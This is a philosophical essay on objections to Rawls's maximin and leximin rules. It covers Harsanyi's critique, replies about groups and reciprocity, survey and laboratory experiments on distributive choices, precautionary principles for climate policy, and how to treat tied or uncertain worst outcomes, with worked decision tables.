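Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, defends Rawls without needing such a number. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, meaning the way its major institutions assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. They do not apply to individual transactions, however many people those affect. Gibson admits that it is unclear whether health care belongs to the basic structure. Some philosophers include any institution whose effects are profound and pervasive, while others include only those with the coercive power of law. A national health policy could plausibly meet either test, so the principles may still apply to Harsanyi's larger cases.

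The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, to whom Gibson is replying, thinks that Rawls's own reasons require applying the difference principle to individuals. He argues that if people are separate, and a gain to one cannot compensate another for a loss, this should be as true of two patients as of two social classes. Gibson answers that the principle does not follow from these ideas alone, because it also depends on reciprocity among people who together produce society's benefits and all have a claim to a share.

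Edward (2022), in *Nozick's "secret" macro-micro objection to Rawls*, finds a related objection to Rawls in the philosopher Robert Nozick's work. Rawls objected to utilitarianism on the ground that it is wrong to make one person suffer for the greater happiness of others. That argument relies on judging what happens to individuals. If we may test principles only against society as a whole, Rawls can no longer use it.

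Gibson's defence may be enough to exclude the doctor and teacher examples. It doesn't exclude the penny example, because there Rawls was already comparing arrangements for a whole society.

### Treating the worst off as a group

Another reply is that the "least advantaged" are a group rather than one person. Rawls suggested that the group might be everyone with less than half the median income, for example, and he accepted that any definition would be somewhat arbitrary. Benefits within the group could then be added up, so a penny for one member would no longer outweigh a large gain for another. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne 2006) examines what this achieves.

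Defining the group by a fixed level allows some trade-offs. Suppose the group consists of everyone below 10, and we compare arrangements by adding up what people have, ignoring anything above 10. Then (1, 10, 10) beats (2, 9, 9) by 21 to 20, whereas leximin ranks them the other way. But the original difficulty returns at the boundary. There, (10, 10, 10) beats (9.999, 1,000, 1,000) by 30 to 29.999, so a difference of 0.001 for one person outweighs gains of 990 for each of the other two.

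A boundary that rises as the best-off person gets richer, such as the average, allows much less. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that, under a few mild conditions, one arrangement can never be more just than another if its worst-off person is worse off than the other's. One condition is that judgements must not run in a circle.

For example, let the group be everyone below the average, and compare (1, 9, 50) with (2, 3, 50). The first two people belong to the group in both arrangements, and their total is 10 in the first and 5 in the second, so adding up benefits within the group would favour the first. But the group also has priority over everyone else. One arrangement is more just than another if everyone who belongs to the group under either does at least as well in it, and at least one of them does better, whatever happens to the others. Each arrangement in the following table is therefore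 more just than the one above it.

| Arrangement | Average | Who is in the group | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9, 50) | 20 | Persons 1 and 2 | |
| (1.5, 9, 9) | 6.5 | Person 1 | Person 1 gains, person 2 keeps 9, person 3 loses |
| (1.8, 3, 3) | 2.6 | Person 1 | Person 1 gains, the others lose |
| (2, 3, 50) | 18.3 | Persons 1 and 2 | Person 1 gains, person 2 keeps 3, person 3 gains |

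If (1, 9, 50) were also more just than (2, 3, 50), the judgements would form a cycle. In the middle rows, person 2 loses the group's protection because the fall in person 3's wealth lowers the average.

Tungodden and Vallentyne find that calculating the group's boundary from the lowest level in society leaves more room for trade-offs. But as long as the group has absolute priority over everyone outside it, a penny for the group still outweighs a billion dollars for the rest.

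### Sacrificing some people for others

A defender of leximin can also accept its consequences and argue that the alternative is worse. If gains to fortunate people can offset losses to the worst-off person at any finite rate, a large enough gain will justify making that person even worse off. A society that accepts one such trade can go on to accept more.

Rawls drew on Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. He thought society treats a person as a means if it puts their needs second because someone else would benefit more. Harsanyi found this a forced reading of Kant. He argued that using someone as a means is using their body, their abilities or perhaps their property for other people's purposes. A patient who goes without a drug to which he had no prior right is not being used in this way. And if putting an important need ahead of a trivial one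 did treat somebody as a mere means, putting the trivial need first would do so even more. Arrow agreed with Rawls that the more able should use their talents on behalf of the less able, but he wondered why this did not count as using the more able as means.

The argument about repeated trades works against leximin too. Suppose two people have 1 and 100, and each policy in a series gives the poorer person another 0.01 and halves what the richer one has. Leximin approves every step. After six steps they have 1.06 and about 1.56, so the poorer person has gained 0.06 and the other has lost more than 98. A limited exchange rate, by contrast, can rise as the worst-off person becomes worse off, so that each further loss needs a larger gain to justify it.

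Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, again denied that the difference principle rested on aversion to uncertainty. He based it on ideas such as reciprocity and publicity (roughly, that citizens know the principles of their society and can justify them to one another). In an earlier passage that Gibson quotes, Rawls imagines what one could say to a well-off person who could have more only by making somebody poorer worse off. The reply is that his well-being depends on other people's cooperation, which he can expect only on reasonable terms. This is a good reason to give the poorer person's loss extra weight, but it is hard to see why reasonable terms would require him to give up a billion dollars to save somebody else a penny.

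### Whether a difference can be small if outcomes have only an order

Another reply is that the objection may not make sense. If we know only the order of the outcomes that leximin uses, we cannot call one gap tiny and another enormous.

Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. One option yields 0.0000001 in the first of a hundred states and 10⁶⁰ in each of the other 99. The other option yields 0.000001 in every state. Maximin selects the second option because its worst outcome is better, though by less than a millionth. Stewart comments that the force of the example depends heavily on being able to measure utility. If only the order of the three amounts matters, we can write them as 1, 2 and 3. The first option then yields 1 in one state and 3 in the rest, while the second always yields 2, so choosing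 the second no longer looks absurd. Stewart adds that such choices are extremely hard to evaluate without any probabilities.

The objection therefore assumes more than leximin does. We have to be able to judge, at least roughly, that the gap at the deciding rank is much smaller than a gap elsewhere. We don't need exact figures or a natural zero. When the gaps belong to different people, we also have to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Arrow noted that adding up utilities requires this comparison, whereas maximin requires only that we can say who is worse off.

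Someone who doesn't know the probabilities of the real states can still make these comparisons by imagining a lottery with known odds. Suppose a chooser would give up an intermediate outcome for a one in 1,000 chance of the best outcome and a 999 in 1,000 chance of the worst. If she values lotteries by their expected utility, moving from the worst outcome to the intermediate one gains her at most a thousandth of the utility she would gain by moving from the worst to the best. As Arrow explained, a utility scale built from such choices already includes her aversion to risk. Dollar figures do not, so a table in dollars may seem shocking partly because readers forget that money matters more to someone who has very little. That can't explain the shock when the differences are measured on a scale built from lotteries.

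Some outcomes come in large steps. If the only possibilities are death, serious injury and full health, no step between them is negligible, so the objection doesn't apply. If outcomes can vary by small degrees but nobody can say how large the gaps are, the chooser can't tell whether the verdict is lopsided. That is a reason to be unsure about the verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict is right.

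### From people to states of the world

Rawls offered the reply about just institutions only to defend the difference principle. He gave no matching reply for the sequence of tables, and it is hard to see what it could be. Schools and competition may narrow the gap between rich and poor, but nothing similar narrows the gap between a gamble's good and bad outcomes. A chooser can still check whether a tiny difference in the table at hand decides the choice at the expense of a large gain. If it doesn't, the objection does not apply to that choice.

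The distinction between large and small scale also doesn't apply to a single chooser, who is not designing the basic structure of a society. But Rawls limited maximin to situations with special features, such as grave risk, and a single chooser can ask whether those features are present, since they don't depend on how many people are involved.

The replies about sacrifice and reciprocity don't apply to a lone chooser, because she has only her own outcomes to weigh. If she accepts a slightly worse disaster in exchange for a much better success, she uses nobody as a means and owes nobody fair terms.

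Grouping carries over to states, because Tungodden and Vallentyne's examples work equally well if the columns represent them. One could group all outcomes below a floor and add them up, but this has the same problems, including the 0.001 difference that decides at the boundary.

Rawls's reply about order applies best here. If a chooser can rank unfamiliar outcomes but cannot compare the gaps between them, leximin may be among the few rules she can apply. But if she can tell that the deciding difference is negligible and the gain she would give up is not, none of Rawls's replies gives her a reason to let that difference decide.

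## How people choose when a small gain to the worst off costs others a great deal

Harsanyi thought that common sense was on his side, and Rawls wanted a theory of justice to fit the judgements people reach on reflection. Several researchers have since asked students to make choices of this kind. The students' answers show how widely people share the intuition behind the objection, and which features of a case they respond to. They can't prove a rule right or wrong, because a majority may be mistaken.

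### One disabled person against one or more gifted children

Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, posed a case much like Harsanyi's to economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück between 1989 and 1994. The students had not yet taken a course on theories of justice. A small society can use a sum of money either to help a severely disabled person learn some very basic things, so that she no longer depends totally on others in some areas of daily life, or to give a highly intelligent child a good education in languages and science. The disabled person is worse off than the child either way. After answering, the students had to choose again on the assumption that the same money would educate two children, then three, then four.

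Leximin helps the disabled person every time. Across eight classes, the 591 students answered as follows.

| Answer | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the disabled person every time | 348 | 59% |
| Switched to the children when there were two | 59 | 10% |
| Switched when there were three | 83 | 14% |
| Switched when there were four | 40 | 7% |
| Chose education every time | 53 | 9% |
| Gave some other pattern of answers | 8 | 1% |

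Thirty-one percent began by helping the disabled person but changed their minds as the number of children grew. Many of them explained that more people would benefit.

A student who switches has rejected absolute priority, because some number of losers was enough to outweigh the disabled person's gain. A student who never switches may still not have accepted it, since someone who thinks the gain is worth the education of ten children would give the same four answers as a follower of leximin. The disabled person's gain, managing part of her daily life, also matters much more than tying shoelaces, Harsanyi's example of a trivial improvement. The questionnaire increased the number of losers but never reduced the gain, so it only partly tests his objection.

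Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, compared some of these classes with new ones that answered the same question in 2002 and 2003. In 1989, 72% of a class of 65 had helped the disabled person every time. In 2003, 32% of 99 students did, and the share who switched had risen from 20% to 52%. The share who chose her over a single child fell much less, from 92% to 86%. The decline in unconditional support remained after Gaertner controlled for age, sex, work experience and family background. He suggests that underfunded universities and Germany's disappointing results in international school tests may have led students to give education more weight. If so, they were comparing the sizes of the benefits, which leximin ignores.

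Answers also differed between countries. When Gaertner and Jungeilges gave the questionnaire to 67 students in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, only two helped the disabled person every time. About half switched, and 24% chose education throughout. Some students may have misunderstood the question, which was in English, and a fifth of the 67 gave answers that are hard to interpret, such as switching to the children and then back again. Even so, the contrast with Osnabrück is too large for either group's answers to represent common sense everywhere.

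Two other cases in the questionnaire test whether only the order of the outcomes matters. In both, a country short of foreign currency can import dialysis machines for people with kidney disease, who are the worst off either way. The alternative is expensive Bordeaux wine for well-off citizens in one version, and vitamin pills and fruit for pregnant women in the other. As prices fall, the wine or the vitamins reach more groups, while the number of dialysis machines stays the same. Leximin requires choosing the machines every time. Of the 591 Osnabrück students, 97% did so when the alternative was wine, but only 44% did when it was vitamins. About a quarter chose the vitamins even when only pregnant women would get them.

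The students therefore cared about what the better-off people stood to lose, as well as who was worst off. Gaertner describes a similar finding by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, who asked applicants to the Hebrew University to divide goods fairly between two people. The utilities were numerically the same in every version. Most applicants favoured the worse-off person when the goods met needs, but when the goods only satisfied tastes, the most popular answer was the division with the highest total utility. Sympathy for the worst off in cases of illness or disability may therefore reflect the urgency of their needs more than the fact that they are worst off.

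### Choosing a principle before knowing one's place

Gaertner's students judged other people's situations from outside. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey tried to recreate Rawls's original position in the laboratory in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 such experiments with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland.

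In the basic version, each student read about four principles:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students passed a test on the principles and practised applying them for small payments. Each group then discussed which principle to adopt and voted by secret ballot. If all the members agreed, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted their principle and assigned each member to an income class at random. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

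The booklet's sample problem includes the distributions (14, 16, 21, 24, 31) and (15, 16, 19, 20, 21), which list incomes in thousands of dollars from the lowest income class to the highest. The second is better under both maximin and leximin because its lowest income is $1,000 higher, even though incomes in the top three classes are $2,000, $4,000 and $10,000 lower.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose maximin, which maximises the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average, and 78% chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. The 81 included groups that faced larger differences in income, groups that divided losses from a $40 credit, and groups whose instructions never mentioned justice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected the larger differences and the losses to make maximin more attractive by drawing attention to the lowest income.

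In their discussions, many students wanted to keep people out of poverty but saw no reason to go further. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things. After that I don't really care." The North American groups set minimums averaging between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, just above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. The Polish groups set much higher minimums, averaging about $19,700.

The vote counts against Rawls's prediction that people would unanimously agree on maximin. It is weaker evidence about leximin, because the booklet told students that maximising the lowest income meant nobody's income could rise unless the poorest people's income rose too, and leximin has no such restriction. Some students also rejected a high minimum because they thought it would discourage work, but Rawls's principle already allows incentives that help the poorest. These groups did not reject absolute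 priority altogether, since a guaranteed minimum has absolute priority until everyone has reached it.

The groups had to agree unanimously, so they may have chosen a guaranteed minimum as a compromise. But members' individual ratings just before the discussion do not suggest that they privately favoured maximin. In groups that went on to choose a guaranteed minimum, it already had the highest average rating, and maximising the lowest income had the lowest. Another study of individual judgements by the political scientist Philip Michelbach and his co-authors found more support for Rawls. When people judged income distributions under strict impartiality, most combined several principles, but a considerable minority ordered their priorities as maximin would.

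*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeats the experiment with groups of language models instructed to act as participants. Of 33 groups, 29 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose the highest minimum. Of the 34 human groups used as a comparison, 23 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and 1 chose the highest minimum. But the result depended on the models, as 14 of 33 groups chose the highest minimum with a set of Chinese models, compared with 4 of 33 with a set of American ones. The main result is not independent support for the students' choice, because language models learn from what people have written.

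### Choosing for oneself without probabilities

The studies above all concern fairness between people, or mix fairness with prudence. In *Min and Max induced rankings*, Vrijdags tested maximin and leximin as rules for a single chooser who doesn't know the probabilities. She asked 101 people in one online experiment and 131 in another, nearly all of them students, to choose between containers of a hundred tickets, each carrying a prize in euros. Participants knew which prizes were in a container but not how many tickets carried each one. They made every choice twice so that Vrijdags could estimate their error rates and correct for them. Ten participants were to play one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

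In four of the choices, one container had two possible prizes and the other had a single guaranteed prize. Leximin always picks the guaranteed prize here, because it is better than the worse of the other two.

| Uncertain prizes | Certain prize | Deciding difference | Forgone gain | Estimated share preferring the certain prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 25 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 94% |
| 15 or 25 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 4% |
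| 10 or 15 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 1% |
| 20 or 25 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 5% |

The top two rows differ only in the size of the certain prize. In both, it ranks between 15 and 25, so a rule that depends only on order must treat the two choices alike. Yet almost everyone took the certain prize when it was €24, and almost no one took it when it was €16. Maskin's derivation of leximin requires that only the order of the outcomes matter, and few participants chose that way. Participants also abandoned leximin when the forgone gain was only four times the deciding difference, a much smaller ratio than in Rawls's or Harsanyi's examples.

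Vrijdags compared whole rules by looking at three choices together. Rules that start with the worst outcome, such as maximin and leximin, predict one pattern of answers. The rule of treating all the prizes in a container as equally likely and choosing the higher average predicts another. She estimated that 3.8% of participants truly had the worst-outcome pattern and 82.1% the averaging pattern.

She also tested choices in which the worst outcomes were equal. Nearly everyone preferred a container with only a €20 prize to one with prizes of €20 and €18. Vrijdags then added a €1 prize to both containers. Under leximin, the shared €1 makes no difference and the container without the €18 is still better, but an estimated 99% of participants now preferred the one with the €18. They probably thought that a third possible prize made it less likely that they would get only €1, which is sensible but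 brings in probabilities. The containers also had different numbers of possible prizes, whereas the options in a decision table all have an outcome in each state. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how people choose in decision tables.

Averaging did not explain every answer either. An estimated 46% of participants preferred a container with prizes of €35, €4 and €3 to one with prizes of €35 and €3, although the first has a lower average (€14 rather than €19). Vrijdags suggests that some people like having more possible outcomes. The 82.1% who fitted the averaging pattern in three choices were therefore not necessarily calculating averages.

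These experiments are strong evidence that people do not generally choose by leximin when small prizes are at stake. But nobody in Vrijdags's experiments faced the kind of grave risk for which Rawls defended maximin. A participant who turned down the certain €16 risked getting €15 instead.

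## Checking whether the case for caution survives a tie between worst outcomes

Rawls would not have told Vrijdags's participants to follow maximin. He thought the rule was reasonable only for choices with three features, a list he borrowed from the economist William Fellner:

- The chooser has no reliable estimate of the probabilities.
- She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
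- The options she would reject have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Each condition makes up for something maximin leaves out. Maximin ignores probabilities, which makes sense only when there are none worth using. It also ignores everything above the worst outcome, so the chooser should have little to gain there. And it rejects an option with a worse worst outcome, so that outcome should be much worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) makes the related argument that the best basis for the difference principle is the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when we know exactly how likely they are.

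In Rawls's table, d3 guarantees a gain of at least $500, while the other two decisions risk a loss of $700 or $800. Maximin is a sensible rule for the chooser if $500 covers what she needs and a loss of $700 would ruin her, but not if she could easily bear the loss.

The conditions also exclude the absurd cases in Rawls's sequence of tables. When n is 1,000, one row has a worst outcome of 0 and the other 0.001. Maximin would be reasonable only if 0 were unbearable and 0.001 were so satisfactory that the chooser hardly cared about getting 1,000 instead. It is hard to see how both could be true unless some threshold lay between 0 and 0.001. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* allows for thresholds in a similar example, where one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Choosing the first, as maximin requires, seems excessively cautious unless the step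 from 5 to 6 crosses a threshold that matters, as it might if six days' food would last until rescue arrived and five days' food would not.

When the worst outcomes differ, Rawls's conditions already answer much of the objection, because they permit maximin only where the difference between those outcomes is large and the chooser cares little about the forgone gain.

### Gardiner's test for environmental policy

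The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a test for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). The precautionary principle is, roughly, that governments should act against serious threats to health or the environment without waiting for scientific proof. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, uses an example from Neil Manson to explain what is wrong with the strongest versions. A sharp cut in American carbon emissions might prevent an environmental disaster, but it might also cause a global depression and end in dictatorship. A principle that forbids any action or inaction that could lead to disaster therefore forbids both making the cut and not making it.

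Maximin escapes this paradox because it compares options with each other. Gardiner recommends it when Rawls's three conditions hold, and he adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks the principle fits climate change, where he takes the real dispute to be over whether the conditions hold, for example, over which outcomes count as unacceptable.

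Clarke objects that few real cases pass the test, because people usually care a lot about the gains. Supporters of genetically modified crops say they could give everyone a secure supply of food. Opponents answer that the crops probably won't do this, and that other methods could. Gardiner interprets these answers as arguments that the potential gains matter little. Clarke finds this implausible, because the opponents seem to care about food security as much as anyone. Gardiner has a point about the other methods, since the crops would add little if the same security were available without them. But the claim that the crops will probably fail relies on a judgment of probability, and the test is meant for cases where we have no reliable probabilities.

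Clarke also notes that Gardiner admits he has no principled way to tell realistic outcomes from far-fetched ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does. Still, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call Gardiner's paper seminal and report that climate ethicists increasingly use principles like his for possible catastrophes.

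Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, proposes an alternative basis for climate precaution, drawn from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians usually let a large enough gain elsewhere outweigh a small loss to the worst off. Such a rule can also distinguish between options whose worst cases are equally bad, which maximin cannot do.

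### When every option can end in the same catastrophe

In Manson's example, either choice could lead to disaster, and Clarke adds that we may be unable to say whether extreme warming or extreme famine would be worse. Being unable to rank two outcomes is different from their being tied. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement in one would make it better than the other. So if we still can't rank them after imagining a famine with slightly fewer deaths, they were never equal, and leximin doesn't allow us to move on to the second-worst outcomes.

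Two options' worst outcomes clearly tie when they are the same event. Suppose a patient has one of three forms of a disease, and her doctors have no idea which. The table shows how many years she would live after each of two treatments. Neither treatment works against form 1, which would kill her at once.

| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 2 | 50 |

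The minimum that maximin guarantees the patient here is immediate death. To satisfy Rawls's condition about gains, she would have to care little whether she dies now or lives another 40 years. Both treatments also have an outcome she could hardly accept, so that possibility gives her no reason to reject one rather than the other. The same problem arises if racing to build advanced AI and pausing could both end in the same disaster.

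That leaves only the lack of probabilities. As Hubin points out, this counts against maximising expected utility but does not support maximin in particular, because many other rules also work without probabilities.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading of the condition about gains, which it credits to Aldred. On this reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, and it is better to choose an option that rules them out. That is a good reason for caution when such an option exists, but neither of the patient's treatments rules out immediate death.

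A principle about the likelihood of catastrophe does not settle the choice either. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, studies a version of the precautionary principle based on one by Peterson. It rules out whichever option is more likely to be fatal, or neither if they are equally likely to be. Form 1 is equally likely whichever treatment the patient chooses, so the principle permits both treatments.

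Stewart proves that this principle is inconsistent with another plausible condition, that an option is better if it makes a bad outcome less likely and everything else is equal. Suppose two treatments are equally likely to kill, and survivors of either live for 2 or 50 years, but one treatment makes 50 years more likely. The precautionary principle permits both treatments, while the other condition rules out the one more likely to give only 2 years. Stewart notes that supporters of precaution may want to drop the part about equal likelihoods and let other considerations decide such cases. They would then need to say what those considerations are, and leximin is one possible answer.

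### Hubin's quasi-dominance argument

Hubin gives a more precise version of Rawls's case for maximin, which makes it easier to see what happens when the worst outcomes tie. He starts from the fact that a chooser has nothing to lose by taking a dominant option. He calls an option quasi-dominant if it is at least roughly as good as its rivals in every state and vastly better in some state. Someone who takes such an option may lose a little but stands to gain a lot.

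No option dominates in Rawls's table, where d1 yields (−7, 8, 12), d2 yields (−8, 7, 14) and d3 yields (5, 6, 8). But these are amounts of money, and Rawls said the chooser cares little about gains above a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 5. The chooser's utilities, which measure how much the amounts matter to her, might then look like this:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
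| d1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| d2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Now d3 is quasi-dominant. It is better by 12 or 13 in c1 and never worse by more than 0.6.

Hubin adds that, because a quasi-dominant option can do slightly worse than an alternative in some states, the chooser must have reason to think that the states in which it does better have more than a negligible probability. With these utilities, d3 has the highest expected utility whenever the probability of c1 is at least 5%, however likely c2 and c3 are. With the original amounts, c1 would need a probability of about 32% to guarantee the same result. The argument therefore requires some information about probabilities, but less than a full comparison of expected utilities. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes has much the same purpose.

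The argument also depends on three assumptions, and Hubin doubts all of them.

One assumption is that gains above the minimum matter very little, however large they are. In the table of utilities, each unit of payoff above 5 adds a tenth as much utility as a unit below 5. At that rate, a payoff of 1,005 would have a utility of 105, which the chooser could not ignore. Hubin argues that Rawls needs each gain above the minimum to be worth at least as much as all later gains combined. He finds this absurd for any reasonable minimum. Most Americans, he says, already have more than the minimum, and they don't regard a $5,000 raise as only insignificantly better than a $500 raise.

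Rawls also has to assume that some option guarantees the minimum, because choosing by maximin cannot improve the payoffs in the table. This assumption conflicts with the one about gains. If we set the minimum high enough that further gains hardly matter, there may be no option that guarantees it, but if we lower it until some option does, further gains will matter a great deal.

The remaining assumption, that only maximin secures the minimum, is false. Any rule that first discards the options below the minimum secures it equally well, whatever the rule does next. Hubin credits the philosopher R. M. Hare with proposing one such rule, which guarantees everyone the minimum and then maximises utility.

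Hubin then grants Rawls the minimum of 5 and the rapidly shrinking gains, and asks whether they support leximin's choice of d3, with payoffs of (5, 6, 8), over d5, with payoffs of (5, 5, 36). If the first unit above 5 adds half a unit of utility, the next adds a quarter, and so on, the utilities are as follows:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.875 |
| d5 | 5 | 5 | almost 6 |

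Neither d3 nor d5 is quasi-dominant. They are equal in c1, d3 is better by 0.5 in c2, and d5 is better by about 0.125 in c3. Rawls cannot reply that the 0.5 matters, because his argument for d3 over d1 and d2 assumed that the chooser cares little about anything above 5. He also cannot say that d5 risks an unacceptable outcome, because its worst outcome is the same satisfactory 5 that d3 guarantees. Hubin concludes that quasi-dominance was probably not essential to Rawls's case, since Rawls accepted the tie-break anyway.

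A defender of leximin could point out that d3 has the higher expected utility in this table as long as c2 is more than a quarter as likely as c3. But this argument relies on an estimate of the odds, and on utilities that Hubin considers unrealistic. If every unit above 5 counts for a tenth of a unit, d5 is worse than d3 by 0.1 in c2 and better by 2.8 in c3. d5 then looks like the quasi-dominant option, so the reasoning that supported maximin in Rawls's table would count against leximin.

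### Setting the shared outcome aside

A defender of leximin can best reply by removing the shared outcome before asking whether caution makes sense. If form 1 will kill the patient whichever treatment she takes, it gives her no reason to prefer either treatment. She should ignore it and compare the treatments for the other two forms. Treatment A then offers 40 or 45 years and treatment B offers 2 or 50. The worst outcomes now differ, so maximin selects A, as leximin does.

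Gardiner's insurance example supports this reply. Suppose a house is worth 300 and fire insurance costs 1. The policy excludes war, but the insurer refunds the premium if war destroys the house.

| | No damage | Fire | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | 299 | 299 | 0 |
| Don't insure | 300 | 0 | 0 |

War leaves the owner with nothing either way, so the worst outcomes tie. It would be silly to conclude that caution gives her no reason to insure against fire. Once we set war aside, she can be sure of 299 if she insures, she could gain only 1 by not insuring, and a fire would ruin her if she didn't. (Without the refund, insuring would leave her worse off by 1 in a war, and both maximin and leximin would tell her not to insure.)

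Expected value also allows her to ignore a shared outcome. If p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of forms 2 and 3, the expected value of treatment A minus that of treatment B is

38p₂ − 5p₃

Both treatments yield 0 in form 1, so whether A is better depends only on how likely forms 2 and 3 are relative to each other.

This argument requires both options to have the same outcome in the same state, but leximin requires only that their worst outcomes be equal, and these may occur in different states. Suppose treatment B gave 50 years for form 1, 2 years for form 2 and immediate death for form 3. Its sorted list would still be (0, 2, 50), and leximin would still choose A. But A would kill the patient if she had form 1, and B would kill her if she had form 3, so she could not ignore either form. A cautious patient would want to use any evidence that one of these forms was more common, because it would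 show which treatment was more likely to kill her.

Someone who values security might refuse to set aside a shared worst outcome, even when it occurs in the same state under both options. Suppose she scores each option by giving half the weight to its worst outcome and half to its average, and compares treatment D, which yields (0, 20, 25), with treatment B, which yields (0, 2, 50). B scores higher, by about 8.7 to 7.5. If we remove the shared 0, D scores higher, by 21.25 to 14. She might explain that she would give up a lot to be certain of 20 more years, but neither treatment can give her that certainty because she may die at once under both, so she may as well try for 50.

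This attitude is coherent, but it fits the insurance case badly. An owner who reasoned this way would value fire insurance less because of a war that the insurance could not affect. It seems more reasonable to judge the options by the states in which they differ.

### Testing the smaller choice

Setting the shared outcome aside leaves a new, smaller choice, and leximin's verdict is justified only if Rawls's conditions hold for that choice too. The possible catastrophe in the original choice does not show that they do.

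The condition about probabilities may fail. The patient's doctors might know nothing about how common form 1 is, but know from earlier patients that forms 2 and 3 are equally common. That is enough for the patient to compare the treatments by expected value, so her ignorance about form 1 is no reason for caution in choosing between them.

If the doctors know nothing about forms 2 and 3 either, the verdict depends on the outcomes. We can see this by comparing treatment B with treatment A, and then with a treatment C that yields 3 years for form 2 and 10 years for form 3.

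| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 2 | 50 |

| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment C | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 2 | 50 |

Leximin rejects treatment B both times, because its second-worst outcome is lower. After we set form 1 aside, the two comparisons look very different.

| | A against B | C against B |
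|---|---|---|
| Minimum guaranteed by leximin's choice | 40 years | 3 years |
| Most the patient could get above that minimum | 10 years | 47 years |
| Worst outcome of the rejected treatment | 2 years | 2 years |
| Deciding difference | 38 years | 1 year |
| Forgone gain | 5 years | 40 years |

Choosing A over B is sound. Many patients would gladly accept a minimum of forty years, the possible extra years matter much less, and dying within two years would be terrible. A also satisfies Hubin's definition of quasi-dominance, because 45 years is roughly as good as 50, and 40 is vastly better than 2. A patient comparing expected years would prefer B only if they thought form 3 was more than 7.6 times as likely as form 2.

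Choosing C over B is unsound. Few people would be so satisfied with three years that they hardly cared about living for 50, and if two years is unacceptable, three is probably not much better. B is the quasi-dominant treatment because, compared with C, the patient loses one year if she has form 2 and gains 40 if she has form 3. To prefer C on expected years, she would have to think form 2 more than 40 times as likely as form 3. A special reason to live for three years, such as seeing a child finish school, would make the extra year more valuable, but to choose C she would still have to care very little about the 40 years she might give up.

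Many real choices will lie between these two. Treatment D, with 20 or 25 years, would guarantee the patient 18 more years than B if she doesn't have form 1, but would give her 25 fewer years if she has form 3. A patient of 75 might consider 20 years entirely satisfactory, while a patient of 20 probably would not. Under leximin, both patients should choose the same treatment, but Rawls's conditions support that choice only for the older one.

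## Treating small or uncertain differences as ties

The patient in the last example knew exactly how many years each treatment would give her. Most real tables contain estimates, and the deciding difference may be smaller than the error in them. Suppose a dry region can build either small reservoirs or a long canal. The table gives the estimated yearly harvest in thousands of tonnes.

| | Severe drought | Dry year | Wet year |
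|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoirs | 0 | 41 | 60 |
| Canal | 0 | 40 | 160 |

A severe drought destroys the whole crop under either scheme, so the tie at rank 1 is certain. Leximin chooses the reservoirs because they are better by 1 at rank 2, even though the other scheme is better by 100 at rank 3.

### Whether the difference exceeds the error

Suppose each estimate for a dry or a wet year has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 10 of the truth. The error in the gap between two estimates then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. If the reservoirs really are better by 1 in a dry year, the estimates will put the two schemes in the wrong order about 47% of the time. Likewise, someone who knew nothing about the harvests beforehand, and then saw an estimate that the reservoirs are better by 1 in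 a dry year, should think there is about a 47% chance that the canal is actually better.

| Estimated gap | Chance that it has the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 23 | 5% |
| 33 | 1% |
| 100 | Less than one in a billion |

So the region would give up an almost certain gain because of a difference that is only slightly more likely than not to be real.

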